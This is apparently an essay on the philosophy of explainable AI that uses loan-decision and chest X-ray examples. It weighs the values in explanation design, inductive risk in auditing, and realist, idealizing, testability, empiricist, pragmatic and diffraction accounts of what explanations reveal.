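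A designer who insists on additivity gets an easy-to-read chart and a theorem to support it, but the chart can't show that two features count only in combination. Hancox-Li and Kumar call this a value-laden choice because it puts a mathematical ideal ahead of the complexity of the data. But as their title suggests, the values they describe are mostly epistemic. Their example shows that an axiom can suit one purpose better than another, not that it rests on a moral or political commitment. Contextual values enter when different people have different purposes. A data scientist who wants to drop useless features may need only the additive list, whereas an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record needs to know that fixing one alone won't help. Making additivity the standard for everybody puts the data scientist's needs ahead of the applicant's.

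Hancox-Li and Kumar make a similar criticism of the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, who tested attributions by setting features to their averages one by one. Applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others, so Hancox-Li and Kumar think the test prioritizes the model over the people it affects. The objection is fair if the result is used as advice. But attributions that account for correlations between features wouldn't be good advice either, because a correlation among past applicants doesn't show what will happen when an applicant changes jobs.

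Hancox-Li and Kumar also describe the history of variable importance. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed that a variable is important if deleting it seriously harms a model's predictions. Other statisticians objected at the time, but measures based on prediction spread, partly because they took little computation and were easy to explain. With different people in charge, the field might have developed a different idea of importance. The present idea is therefore historically contingent, though this doesn't make any particular measurement wrong.

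They object to presenting a method that serves some purposes as if it served all of them, but they don't consider values a fault in themselves. They recommend involving marginalised people in designing explanations, and suggest charts that prevent an obvious misreading, for example by showing the contributions of strongly correlated features as less certain. User studies would need to test whether such charts help, since unfamiliar displays can also confuse people.

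### Which features a person should change

A counterfactual explanation treats income as a number that can go up by itself. People raise their incomes by changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise, and Barocas and colleagues show why the difference matters. Suppose a lender gives one point for every thousand of income and two for every year in the current job, and requires 50 points. A man who earns 35,000 after five years in his job has 45 points, so the explanation he gets is that he needs to earn another 5,000. If he takes a new job at 40,000, his years in the job go back to zero and his score falls to 40. If he stays for another year and gets a raise of 3,000, he reaches 50.

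The counterfactual is true, since someone with an income of 40,000 and five years in the job does score 50. It is poor advice because he may have no way to reach that income and tenure. Whether he should wait or work longer hours depends on how soon he needs the loan and what he would have to give up to do the extra work. The bank can guess his preferences, which Barocas and colleagues describe as "paternalism in the name of autonomy". It can also ask about his circumstances, but that intrudes further on his privacy.

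*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends giving people several different counterfactuals in many situations, and measuring closeness in a way that suits the case. The man could then choose among them. But each counterfactual reveals a little more about the model, and a lender that wants to keep its model secret will not reveal many. A provider with an interest in the outcome therefore has some freedom to choose which explanation to show.

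### How much detail is enough

Researchers can read a network's weights exactly, but this doesn't tell them how precise an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps of a faithful explanation to "closely match" the model's activations. They also describe explanations as compressions, shorter versions that help people understand. Someone therefore has to decide how close the match must be and what the shorter version can leave out.

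A short rule might match the bank's model for 980 of 1,000 applicants, with 15 of the 20 exceptions among the 50 applicants over 70. The rule would agree with the model 98% of the time overall but differ from it for 30% of the older applicants and about 0.5% of the rest. Adding three conditions would correct most of the errors but make the rule harder to remember.

The short rule's errors fall mainly on one group, much as in the sleeping drug example. If they were scattered at random, choosing between the two rules would only mean trading accuracy against simplicity, both epistemic values. A developer who wants a rough idea of the model could reasonably accept the short rule, but an auditor checking for age discrimination could not. The auditor's purpose is probably clear enough to make the rule's adequacy a plain fact, as a defender of value-neutrality might argue, but for many purposes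 nobody has said how many errors are acceptable, or for whom.

Kasirzadeh links how much explanation people need to inductive risk. People who sort pictures of dogs by breed for fun may need very little. When a model helps decide who gets a job, she thinks people may also need to know about the training data and the algorithm's design. She warns that a minimal explanation, such as "you would have got the credit card with John's age and salary", may let a company hide factors that mattered more.

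### When to report a finding

The argument about the consequences of error is clearest when someone has to decide whether to act on an explanation. Suppose an auditor studies the bank's model and thinks there is a 30% chance that it relies on a proxy for ethnicity, such as postcode. If she reports this and the model doesn't use a proxy, the bank pays for a pointless investigation and may lose customers. If she says nothing and the model does use one, applicants continue to suffer discrimination.

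Let p be the probability that the model uses the proxy, and assume that only mistakes have a cost. The expected costs are then

reporting: (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

staying silent: p × C(miss)

Reporting has the lower expected cost when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a false alarm costs 1 unit, her 30% leads to these results:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold for reporting | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
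| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Stay silent |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Report |

Her evidence and her probability are the same in both rows. At 30%, she should report if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and no attribution or heatmap can supply that ratio. Because the bank bears most of the harm from a false alarm and applicants bear most of the harm from a miss, she has to decide how much each side's losses should count.

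She could also look for more evidence. Suppose a further test would settle the matter but adds a loss of 0.5 units. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that is more than the expected loss from staying silent. If a miss carries a loss of 9, it is less than the expected loss from reporting straight away. How bad each mistake is therefore affects how long she should investigate as well as what she does at the end.

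### Can analysts keep values out?

The auditor could write "30%" in her report and let a regulator choose the threshold. Philosophers usually credit this reply to Richard Jeffrey, who answered Rudner in 1956, although Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey thought the view faced "great difficulties". Reporting the number is good practice where it works, because the regulator has more authority than the auditor to decide how bad discrimination is compared with a false alarm, and a bare "yes" or "no" would hide the auditor's own judgment on that question.

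But to arrive at the 30%, the auditor has to decide which proxies to test, how many tests to run and how much weight to give to similar cases. Another competent auditor might arrive at 20% or 40%. That difference would change the decision if the threshold were 30%, but not if it were 10% or 50%. She can report the range and describe her main choices, though not every small one, and the more she includes, the fewer people will understand the report. A letter to a loan applicant has even less room for this, because the law requires the lender to state specific reasons.

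A second reply is that values affect which question is asked but not its answer. The bank may have moral reasons for comparing an applicant with people who just passed, but her 10-point shortfall on debts is simple arithmetic. This reply is right about most attributions, and the value-free ideal allows values to guide the choice of question. Sterkenburg suggests treating the choice of a fairness measure similarly, as part of stating what a learning algorithm should achieve, but concedes that in real systems stating the problem is hard to separate from solving it. Labelling internal features raises the same difficulty. A researcher who searches for "deception" may decide whether a polite lie or a bluff in poker counts only while reading the examples, so she is changing the question while answering it.

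Epistemic reasons may also be enough for some design choices. Sterkenburg's example is a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits from US mail. Its designers knew that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, and they built this into the network. This reason is epistemic because it depends on what images are like rather than on what anyone wants. For other choices, such as how to measure errors during training, the evidence did not single out one option, and the designers chose partly for convenience.

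An analyst who explains a prediction similarly has an epistemic reason to use 1,000 reference cases rather than 100, because the estimate will be more precise. If she stops at 1,000 because her computer is slow, her reason is practical but hardly political, and philosophers disagree about whether such reasons count as values in the relevant sense. The lack of a decisive epistemic reason for a choice does not by itself show that the choice was made for a moral reason. Sterkenburg concludes that both epistemic and other reasons influence the design of learning algorithms, and that recognising the epistemic ones helps to identify the others.

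### Value-laden, biased, arbitrary and false

"Value-laden", "false", "arbitrary" and "biased" describe different things, though people often treat them as similar complaints. The bank made a value-laden choice when it told the applicant about debts of 8,000, but the explanation was true, because the model does give the altered application 0.51. If the model gave 0.47, the explanation would be false, whatever the bank's motives. If the software had chosen at random between debts and income, the choice would be arbitrary, but the explanation would still be true. The bank's letters would be biased if it regularly gave men advice they could follow and women advice they couldn't, even if every letter was accurate.

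Running the model once can expose a false counterfactual, while finding the bias would require comparing many letters. The word "bias" can be misleading because machine learning researchers use *inductive bias* for any assumption that lets an algorithm go beyond its data. The digit reader's assumption about images was a bias in this sense, and it made the network work better.

If some values are unavoidable, people need a way to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* declares the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, though it notes that philosophers of science still debate the ideal. The paper describes several ways to make this distinction. Some people judge the values themselves, for instance by accepting fairness and rejecting discrimination. Others look at the consequences. Douglas looks at the role that values play,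 and allows them to influence how much evidence is enough but not to directly determine whether a claim is accepted.

Under Douglas's rule, the auditor may use a threshold of 0.1 because she thinks discrimination is much worse than a false alarm, but she may not raise her estimate from 30% to 60% for the same reason. The rule keeps the most plausible part of the value-free ideal, since wanting the bank to be guilty is no evidence that it is.

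*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes a further requirement that any way of handling values should lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose, users and setting. A SHAP chart may be adequate for a developer who wants to find a bug but not for an applicant who wants to know what to change. The requirement is less helpful when purposes conflict, as when a bank wants fewer complaints and an applicant wants grounds to complain. The paper allows people to reject some purposes outright, but only with a moral argument.

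### Telling people which values were involved

A more modest response is *value transparency*, which means telling people about the values behind a choice that affects them. The bank could write, "We compared you with people who only just qualified, because we expect you will want to apply again." The applicant could then ask for the other comparison.

Such a statement reveals the bank's motives but not necessarily the effects of its choice. Kasirzadeh cites a study of a healthcare allocation system whose designers used predicted costs to measure the benefit of care, which led to seriously harmful decisions about Black patients. A truthful explanation of why they used costs would not have revealed the harm. Somebody had to examine the results for different groups to find it.

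The same applies to the lender that advised a man to earn 5,000 more. It may have meant well and explained its reasons, but unless it finds out what people do after reading the letter, it won't learn that its advice sends them into new jobs and lowers their scores. Even when the effects are known, value words such as "fair" can be ambiguous. A bank that calls its explanations fair may mean that it compares every applicant with the same group, while an applicant may take it to mean that she will get advice she is able to follow.

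## Competing accounts of what an explanation reveals

When a bank tells an applicant why it compared her with one group of people and not another, she learns something about the bank's values, but not necessarily what the explanation describes. Philosophers disagree about that even when they accept every number in the explanation. Some think a good explanation describes mechanisms inside the model. Others think it is a useful simplification, a hypothesis that needs testing, or something that exists only once people apply a tool to a model.

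The earlier X-ray example shows where the accounts disagree. One hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases, and it puts a metal marker bearing its label on the patient's shoulder. Suppose the network scores each X-ray from 0 to 1 for pneumonia and reports the disease at 0.50 or above. A man at that hospital has heart failure and no pneumonia, but his X-ray scores 0.90. A researcher makes a heatmap by covering one region at a time and colouring it according to how far the score falls. On the heatmap, the marker is bright red and the lungs are nearly blank. She then covers the marker and the lungs together.

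| Marker | Lungs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Covered | 0.88 |
| Covered | Visible | 0.40 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.10 |

Covering the marker lowers the score by 0.50, while covering the lungs lowers it by 0.02. But when the marker is not visible, covering the lungs lowers the score by 0.30, so the network can use the lungs but mostly doesn't when the marker is visible.

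### Mechanisms inside the model

A realist treats the heatmap as a clue to something that exists in the network whether or not anyone looks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism. They call the usual practice in XAI "divide and conquer", because researchers pick a separate method for each question and setting. This gives useful answers to narrow questions, but in their view it doesn't show how the system works as a whole.

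CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, illustrates the gap between showing what a model relied on and explaining why. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing and not on the fruit. Researchers found the reason by examining CLIP's neurons, some of which respond to both images and text. The X-ray heatmap has the same limitation. It highlights the marker, but the network might be responding to the hospital's name, to metal, or to anything bright near the shoulder.

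Kästner and Crook want researchers to coordinate several kinds of work. *Decomposition* breaks a behaviour into smaller tasks, *localisation* assigns each task to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the system from what the researchers have learned. For the X-ray network, a researcher might propose that one part detects the marker, another assesses the lungs, and a third combines the results so that the marker dominates. She would look for units that are active when the marker is present, test them on drawn markers and other metal objects, and build a small network by hand to see whether it behaves the same way. Olah and colleagues built a copy of their curve detectors by hand, which Kästner and Crook regard as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

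On this account, the meaning lies in the network's organisation, and a good explanation lets people predict and control what the network does in new situations. If the three-part account is right, pasting the marker onto a healthy person's X-ray should raise the score, and disabling the marker detector should remove that effect without changing the lungs' contribution. The account depends partly on the observer, since Kästner and Crook say that which elements of a system are relevant depends on someone's goals. But whether the network has a marker detector is independent of the goals that lead a researcher to look for one.

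However, the network may have no parts that people can name. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, cite Fazi's argument that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, so someone who opens the black box may find nothing to translate. They also point to a group of internal features that Anthropic's researchers labelled "Michael Jordan". Some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to the basketball player.

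Kästner and Crook answer that scientists often begin without the right concepts and invent them as they go. Researchers also have complete knowledge of a network's design, training data and weights, which nobody has for a brain. They say that networks can be broken down into understandable parts to varying degrees, and that only serious attempts can show how far this is possible for a particular network. That is a good reason to try, though it doesn't guarantee success with any one network. The prospects for the marker are fairly good, because it is a distinct object with a name. They would be worse if the network had learned a faint difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines, spread over the whole image.

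The work is also slow and expensive. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may carry over to others. They also argue that requiring slow work has an advantage where mistakes are dangerous, because it gives policymakers time to catch up.

### Useful simplifications

Critics of LIME and similar methods object instead that these methods rationalise a model's output after the fact, leaving people with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They point out that LIME's linear formula works nothing like a neural network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding.

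He argues that successful science is full of deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealizations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature, and treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Biologists have explained why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model that has infinitely many bats, all reproducing asexually. No such population exists, but leaving out the incidental details of real ones makes it easier to see that bats who share with other sharers do better in the long run.

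Fleisher finds three benefits of idealization in LIME too: it gives people a formula simple enough to follow, flags features that make no important difference, and isolates the causal pattern people care about. A LIME display of the X-ray might show the marker and grey out everything else. This is literally false, since the lungs contribute 0.02 to this patient's score and would contribute 0.30 without the marker, but it directs a doctor to what decided the case. In a similar example from Fleisher, a classifier relies on the background of animal photographs, and the display lets developers see that something is wrong.

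A simple explanation can also be mistaken, and if nobody knows how the network works, it is unclear how anyone can tell an idealization from an error. Fleisher replies that scientists face roughly the same problem when they study the climate or subatomic particles, and that they judge a model by its fit with the evidence, its predictions and its explanatory power. He admits that many current uses of XAI may not meet this standard, because different methods give conflicting explanations and people can design models that make the methods give misleading ones.

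His reply shows that there is no objection in principle, which is all he claims. But a physicist who uses the gas law knows roughly when it stops working, whereas a doctor with a single heatmap cannot know that the lungs start to matter once the marker is gone.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets out *bounded factivity*, under which a good explanation openly states its limits and has to be true only within them. "The lungs hardly affect the score" would fail, but "the lungs hardly affect the score in X-rays that show this marker" might pass, if more patients gave the same result.

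Oh is mainly interested in what scientists can learn about the world through a model. On this view of *mediated understanding*, knowledge comes from combining the model's behaviour with an explanation method, knowledge of the subject and further empirical work. Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Their best-performing model relied on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, and not on the beta cells that researchers have traditionally emphasised. The explanations also suggested that fat cells lie closer to the pancreas's hormone-producing islets in people with diabetes. Most of the evidence for this came from the team's later measurements of those distances, which they analysed with adjustments for age, sex and body mass index.

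Oh argues that even a confounding variable like the hospital's marker can advance understanding. Here, people would learn something about where the training cases came from, though nothing about the biology of pneumonia.

Ghassemi and colleagues worry that people see what they expect in such explanations and become overconfident. Oh points out that human experts have the same weakness and we still consult them. This is true but not very reassuring, because heatmaps did little to help clinicians who were using a biased model. Oh's better answer is that the further empirical work can expose a wrong reading, whoever made it. Oh also concedes that the framework rests mainly on one case study and has no measurable criterion for how tight the bounds should be.

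### Passing tests and fitting the record

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to illustrate the value of explanation. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured sailors of the disease, and the British navy began issuing a daily ration in 1797. But the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century, because some suppliers had boiled the juice or stored it in copper tubes and others had substituted West Indian limes. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C. The researcher who knows that covering the marker lowers the score is in Lind's position, because she has a reliable intervention but can't say when it will stop working.

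Boge and Mosig want XAI outputs, or the explanations they help people reach, to be testable like any scientific explanation. People need background knowledge to gain understanding from an output, as they do with other scientific representations, so Boge and Mosig don't claim that it normally explains anything by itself. On their account, much of a heatmap's meaning comes from the research around it.

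Boge and Mosig also separate what a model has learned from how it learned or stored it. Particle physicists removed certain physical information from the data given to a network and found that the network's performance collapsed. This showed that the network depended on the information, but not how it worked internally. A realist would consider this result incomplete, but Boge and Mosig think it can be enough, particularly when scientists want to learn about the world rather than the network.

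The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model can provide understanding when good evidence links it to the world, even if nobody can follow its workings. Boge and Mosig reply that accurate predictions aren't enough. They use the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins after training on about 170,000 known structures. It has excellent evidence behind it but gives no mechanism for why proteins fold as they do.

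A heatmap of a shoulder can't be tested until the researcher makes a claim about what it shows, such as "the network responds to this hospital's marker". A colleague might propose "the network responds to any metal on the shoulder", which also fits the four scores. If they paste another hospital's marker over the first, her claim predicts a score near 0.40 and his predicts one near 0.90. The demand for testability therefore leaves interpretation in place but requires people to state it.

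*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, February 2026) sets a less demanding standard for explanations. It builds on *constructive empiricism*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with everything observable. On this view, scientists can accept and use a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. Müller and colleagues accordingly don't claim to find a model's "true reasoning".

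One proposal is to keep a permanent record of a model's inputs and outputs, along with a simple surrogate model that must agree with every entry. When a new case contradicts the surrogate, the people maintaining it must repair it by a documented procedure. This is stricter than LIME, which tolerates errors on cases already seen, but it doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will match the model on unseen cases.

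They tried it on a network that predicts the age class of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from seven measurements. The surrogate consists of box-shaped rules, each giving a range for up to three measurements that LIME had scored as important. If no suitable box contains a new animal, the program stretches one to include it or, failing that, makes a new box for that animal alone. If an animal lands in a box with the wrong class, the program dissolves the box and reassigns its contents. The network's accuracy was only 0.64, and the surrogate has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its correct predictions. An adequate account of the X-ray network would likewise have to reproduce its misdiagnosis of pneumonia in the man with heart failure.

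"Pneumonia if the marker is visible" and "pneumonia if there is metal on the shoulder" both fit the table, since the two cases that scored above 0.50 are the ones with the marker in view. Müller and colleagues would let people choose the more useful rule until an observation rules one out. That is an uncomfortable policy for a hospital, where the observation may be another misdiagnosed patient. Meeting Boge and Mosig's demand would mean looking for the deciding case first.

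Fitting past cases is also easy. A list of every previous X-ray and its score would fit them perfectly, and a surrogate that keeps adding boxes for single cases becomes more like such a list. Müller and colleagues can answer that they also value compact rules, and that their documentation can record how often new data makes a repair necessary. Someone who sees a repair every week will know not to rely on the rules for the next patient.

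Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable applies oddly to neural networks. Electrons are too small to see, but anyone with access to a network can print the value of every neuron. Müller and colleagues allow such extra measurements into the record, and used LIME scores this way to reduce the number of rival surrogates. If the record also included neuron values, the empiricist and the realist would be working from the same data. They would still disagree about whether to believe that a certain group of neurons *detects* the marker or just use that description because it works.

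### What the listener needs

Pragmatic accounts start from the person asking for an explanation. Andrés Páez also puts understanding before explanation, and Fleisher describes Páez's work as complementary to his own. A means-end account from 2022 bases the choice of explanation on the topic, the audience and the goal.

An engineer who wants to repair the network may need the whole table and the neurons behind it. A radiologist with a patient waiting needs to know only that this score reflects the marker and that she should disregard it. The patient may want to know whether anyone examined his lungs properly. The same heatmap of the same network is a good start for the engineer, nearly sufficient for the radiologist and almost useless to the patient, because its meaning lies in how it answers each person's question.

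A pragmatist can let the audience decide which true information is relevant. If the audience's goal were the only measure of an explanation, a hospital manager who wants to calm patients could call a comforting but false heatmap a success. Fleisher says the reasons an institution gives people for its decisions must be the real ones, and people must be able to understand them. A heatmap that moved the red patch from the shoulder to the lungs would not give the real reason, even if it calmed the patient.

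Kästner and Crook also accept that people need different explanations, so pragmatism and realism about mechanisms are largely compatible, but they differ over priority. A pragmatist sees no reason to map a whole network unless someone's question requires it, whereas Kästner and Crook think that safety in high-stakes uses often requires such a map.

### Lens, mirror and diffraction

Morreale and colleagues reject three assumptions that they find in mainstream XAI and that most of these positions share: that what needs explaining exists within the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that the tools and the person using them have a negligible effect on it. They use three optical images to classify views of knowledge. In the first, a tool is a *lens* that shows what is there. In the second, it is a *mirror* that reflects something real but distorts it. In these first two,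 the meaning is already in the model.

Their own view follows the third image, *diffraction*, which they take from the philosopher Karen Barad. Light passing through two narrow slits makes a pattern of bright and dark bands. In experiments with single particles, the pattern disappears if the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through. Barad concludes more generally that observer, instrument and object become separate things only through a particular arrangement, which makes an "agential cut" between them. On this view, they don't exist separately before they interact.

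Morreale and colleagues write the difference in symbols. For the lens, the tool turns the model M into φ(M), where φ changes almost nothing. For the mirror, φ distorts. For diffraction they write

δ = D(M, A, H, C)

where A is the tool, H the human, C the context and δ the result of all four together. People then read several such results against one another. On this account, the red patch on the shoulder is only a set of coloured pixels until someone describes it, and the description draws on hospital routines, medical training and the way the software divides the image. A good explanation makes these contributions visible and sets several readings side by side. Morreale and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined tool for a music generator. Its users change the prompt or the training catalogue and find that "sacred" brings in organs and choirs only when the catalogue includes songs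 from a certain region. They haven't built or tested the tool, and they describe their framework as primarily conceptual.

They are right that heatmaps depend on an apparatus. If the researcher had blurred the marker instead of covering it, the score might have fallen by 0.45. She also chose to treat those pixels as one region. The phrase "the hospital's label" makes sense only where hospitals label X-rays.

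But the network's weights already determined that the covered image would score 0.40 before she ran her test, and anyone who runs a copy will get the same number. If the man received his wrong diagnosis on Monday and she made the heatmap on Tuesday, the marker had already raised his score before the heatmap existed. The slit experiments are a poor guide to this case because running the network on an altered image leaves its weights unchanged, and the original image still scores 0.90 afterwards. Even the diffraction formula takes the model as an input.

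A follower of Barad could answer that "the marker raised his score" already depends on a cut, since someone had to separate the marker from the rest of the picture. Another inquiry might blame the way the developers collected their data. But both descriptions can be true of what happened on Monday. The answer supports having several explanations, as Morreale and colleagues want in practice, but it doesn't show that the facts came into being on Tuesday. Morreale and colleagues also rely on such facts when they criticize the "Michael Jordan" label, because their criticism works only if the features respond more strongly to air conditioners, whatever anyone has called them.

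Their argument is stronger when the tool replaces the network it is meant to explain. Anthropic's researchers, for example, trace features in a simplified replacement for the network, which Morreale and colleagues compare to a copy without an original. A reader may be studying something that the tool largely made. Researchers can still investigate this gap by measuring how far the copy departs from the network and repeating their interventions on the network itself. Explanations can also change a model over time. If the hospital sees the heatmap, removes its markers and has the network retrained, the next version will differ partly because of the explanation.

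### What particular methods assume

Mattioli and colleagues assign their four heatmap methods to philosophical camps based on how each method's inventors defined and defended an explanation in the original paper.

| Method | What counts as an explanation | How the inventors justified it | Camp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | Something that exists and is fully attainable | Calculus | Logical positivist |
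| Grad-CAM | Something that exists | Whether it locates the object in the image | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Values that sum to roughly the output | Visual evidence | Interpretive |
| Integrated Gradients | A relation to a reference image | Argument about desirable properties | Postmodern |

The third column matters most for the X-ray. Suppose someone tested Grad-CAM by checking whether its bright areas fall inside boxes that doctors have drawn around diseased lungs. A heatmap that highlighted the marker would score badly, even though it correctly showed what the network was using. Visual evidence carries a similar risk, because a doctor who expects the lungs to be highlighted may prefer a heatmap that hides the network's fault.

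The division into camps is less firm. Mattioli and colleagues call relevance propagation interpretive, meaning that explanations exist only in human minds. Morreale and colleagues treat the same method as a lens that uncovers, without distortion, relevance assumed to be already spread over the pixels. Both describe the same algorithm, so a method's assumptions seem to depend largely on what people claim about it. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that later work may justify a method on the terms of a different camp from the one in which it began.

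They also warn that scientific fields such as medicine should use only methods compatible with a belief in a reality outside the mind, which would exclude "postmodern" ones. This warning goes too far if the only fault of Integrated Gradients is needing a reference image. A mountain's height is measured from sea level, and surveyors can still get it wrong. The difference between this X-ray and a reference X-ray without a marker is just as real, provided the doctor knows which reference the software used.

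### Three senses of "objective"

People who call a heatmap objective may mean that it is free of judgement, that different observers agree on it, or that others can show it to be wrong. A heatmap can be objective in one of these senses but not another. Five radiologists may agree that a heatmap over the lungs looks right even though the network is using the marker. Others can correct a researcher who publishes her images and code, even if nobody yet agrees with her. A program can calculate the fall of 0.50 without judgement, but only after she has chosen what to cover.

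Only the position that Mattioli and colleagues call logical positivist aims at freedom from judgement, and only for gradients, not for the conclusion that the network has learned to recognise a hospital. The other positions drop freedom from judgement and keep the remaining two senses in different forms.

| Position | Agreement between observers | Openness to correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanisms (Kästner and Crook) | Different lines of evidence should point to the same parts | Interventions or a rebuilt copy can fail |
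| Idealization (Fleisher) | On predictions, though people may simplify differently | Predictions can fail |
| Mediated understanding (Oh) | On the follow-up measurements | Measurements can refute the hypothesis |
| Testability (Boge and Mosig) | On the results of tests | The main requirement |
| Constructive empiricism (Müller and colleagues) | On whether the surrogate fits the record | Every mismatch forces a repair |
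| Pragmatic accounts | Among people with the same question and goal | People may find that it doesn't serve the goal, or isn't true |
| Diffraction (Morreale and colleagues) | Not required, since disagreement is informative | People can challenge what an explanation leaves out |

Morreale and colleagues come closest to giving up agreement between methods. They still write that an explanation gains credibility where different methods repeatedly converge, as Hacking valued in microscopes. Unlike him, they treat divergence as material for interpretation rather than mainly as a sign that one instrument has gone wrong.

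Every position leaves some room for correction, but this depends on access to the system as well as on philosophy. The researcher can cover the marker and run the network again, but the man with heart failure can't, even if the hospital shows him the heatmap. He needs someone who can rerun the network on his X-ray and is willing to tell him the result. Morreale and colleagues point out that seeing how a system works is of little use to people who have no power to seek a remedy.
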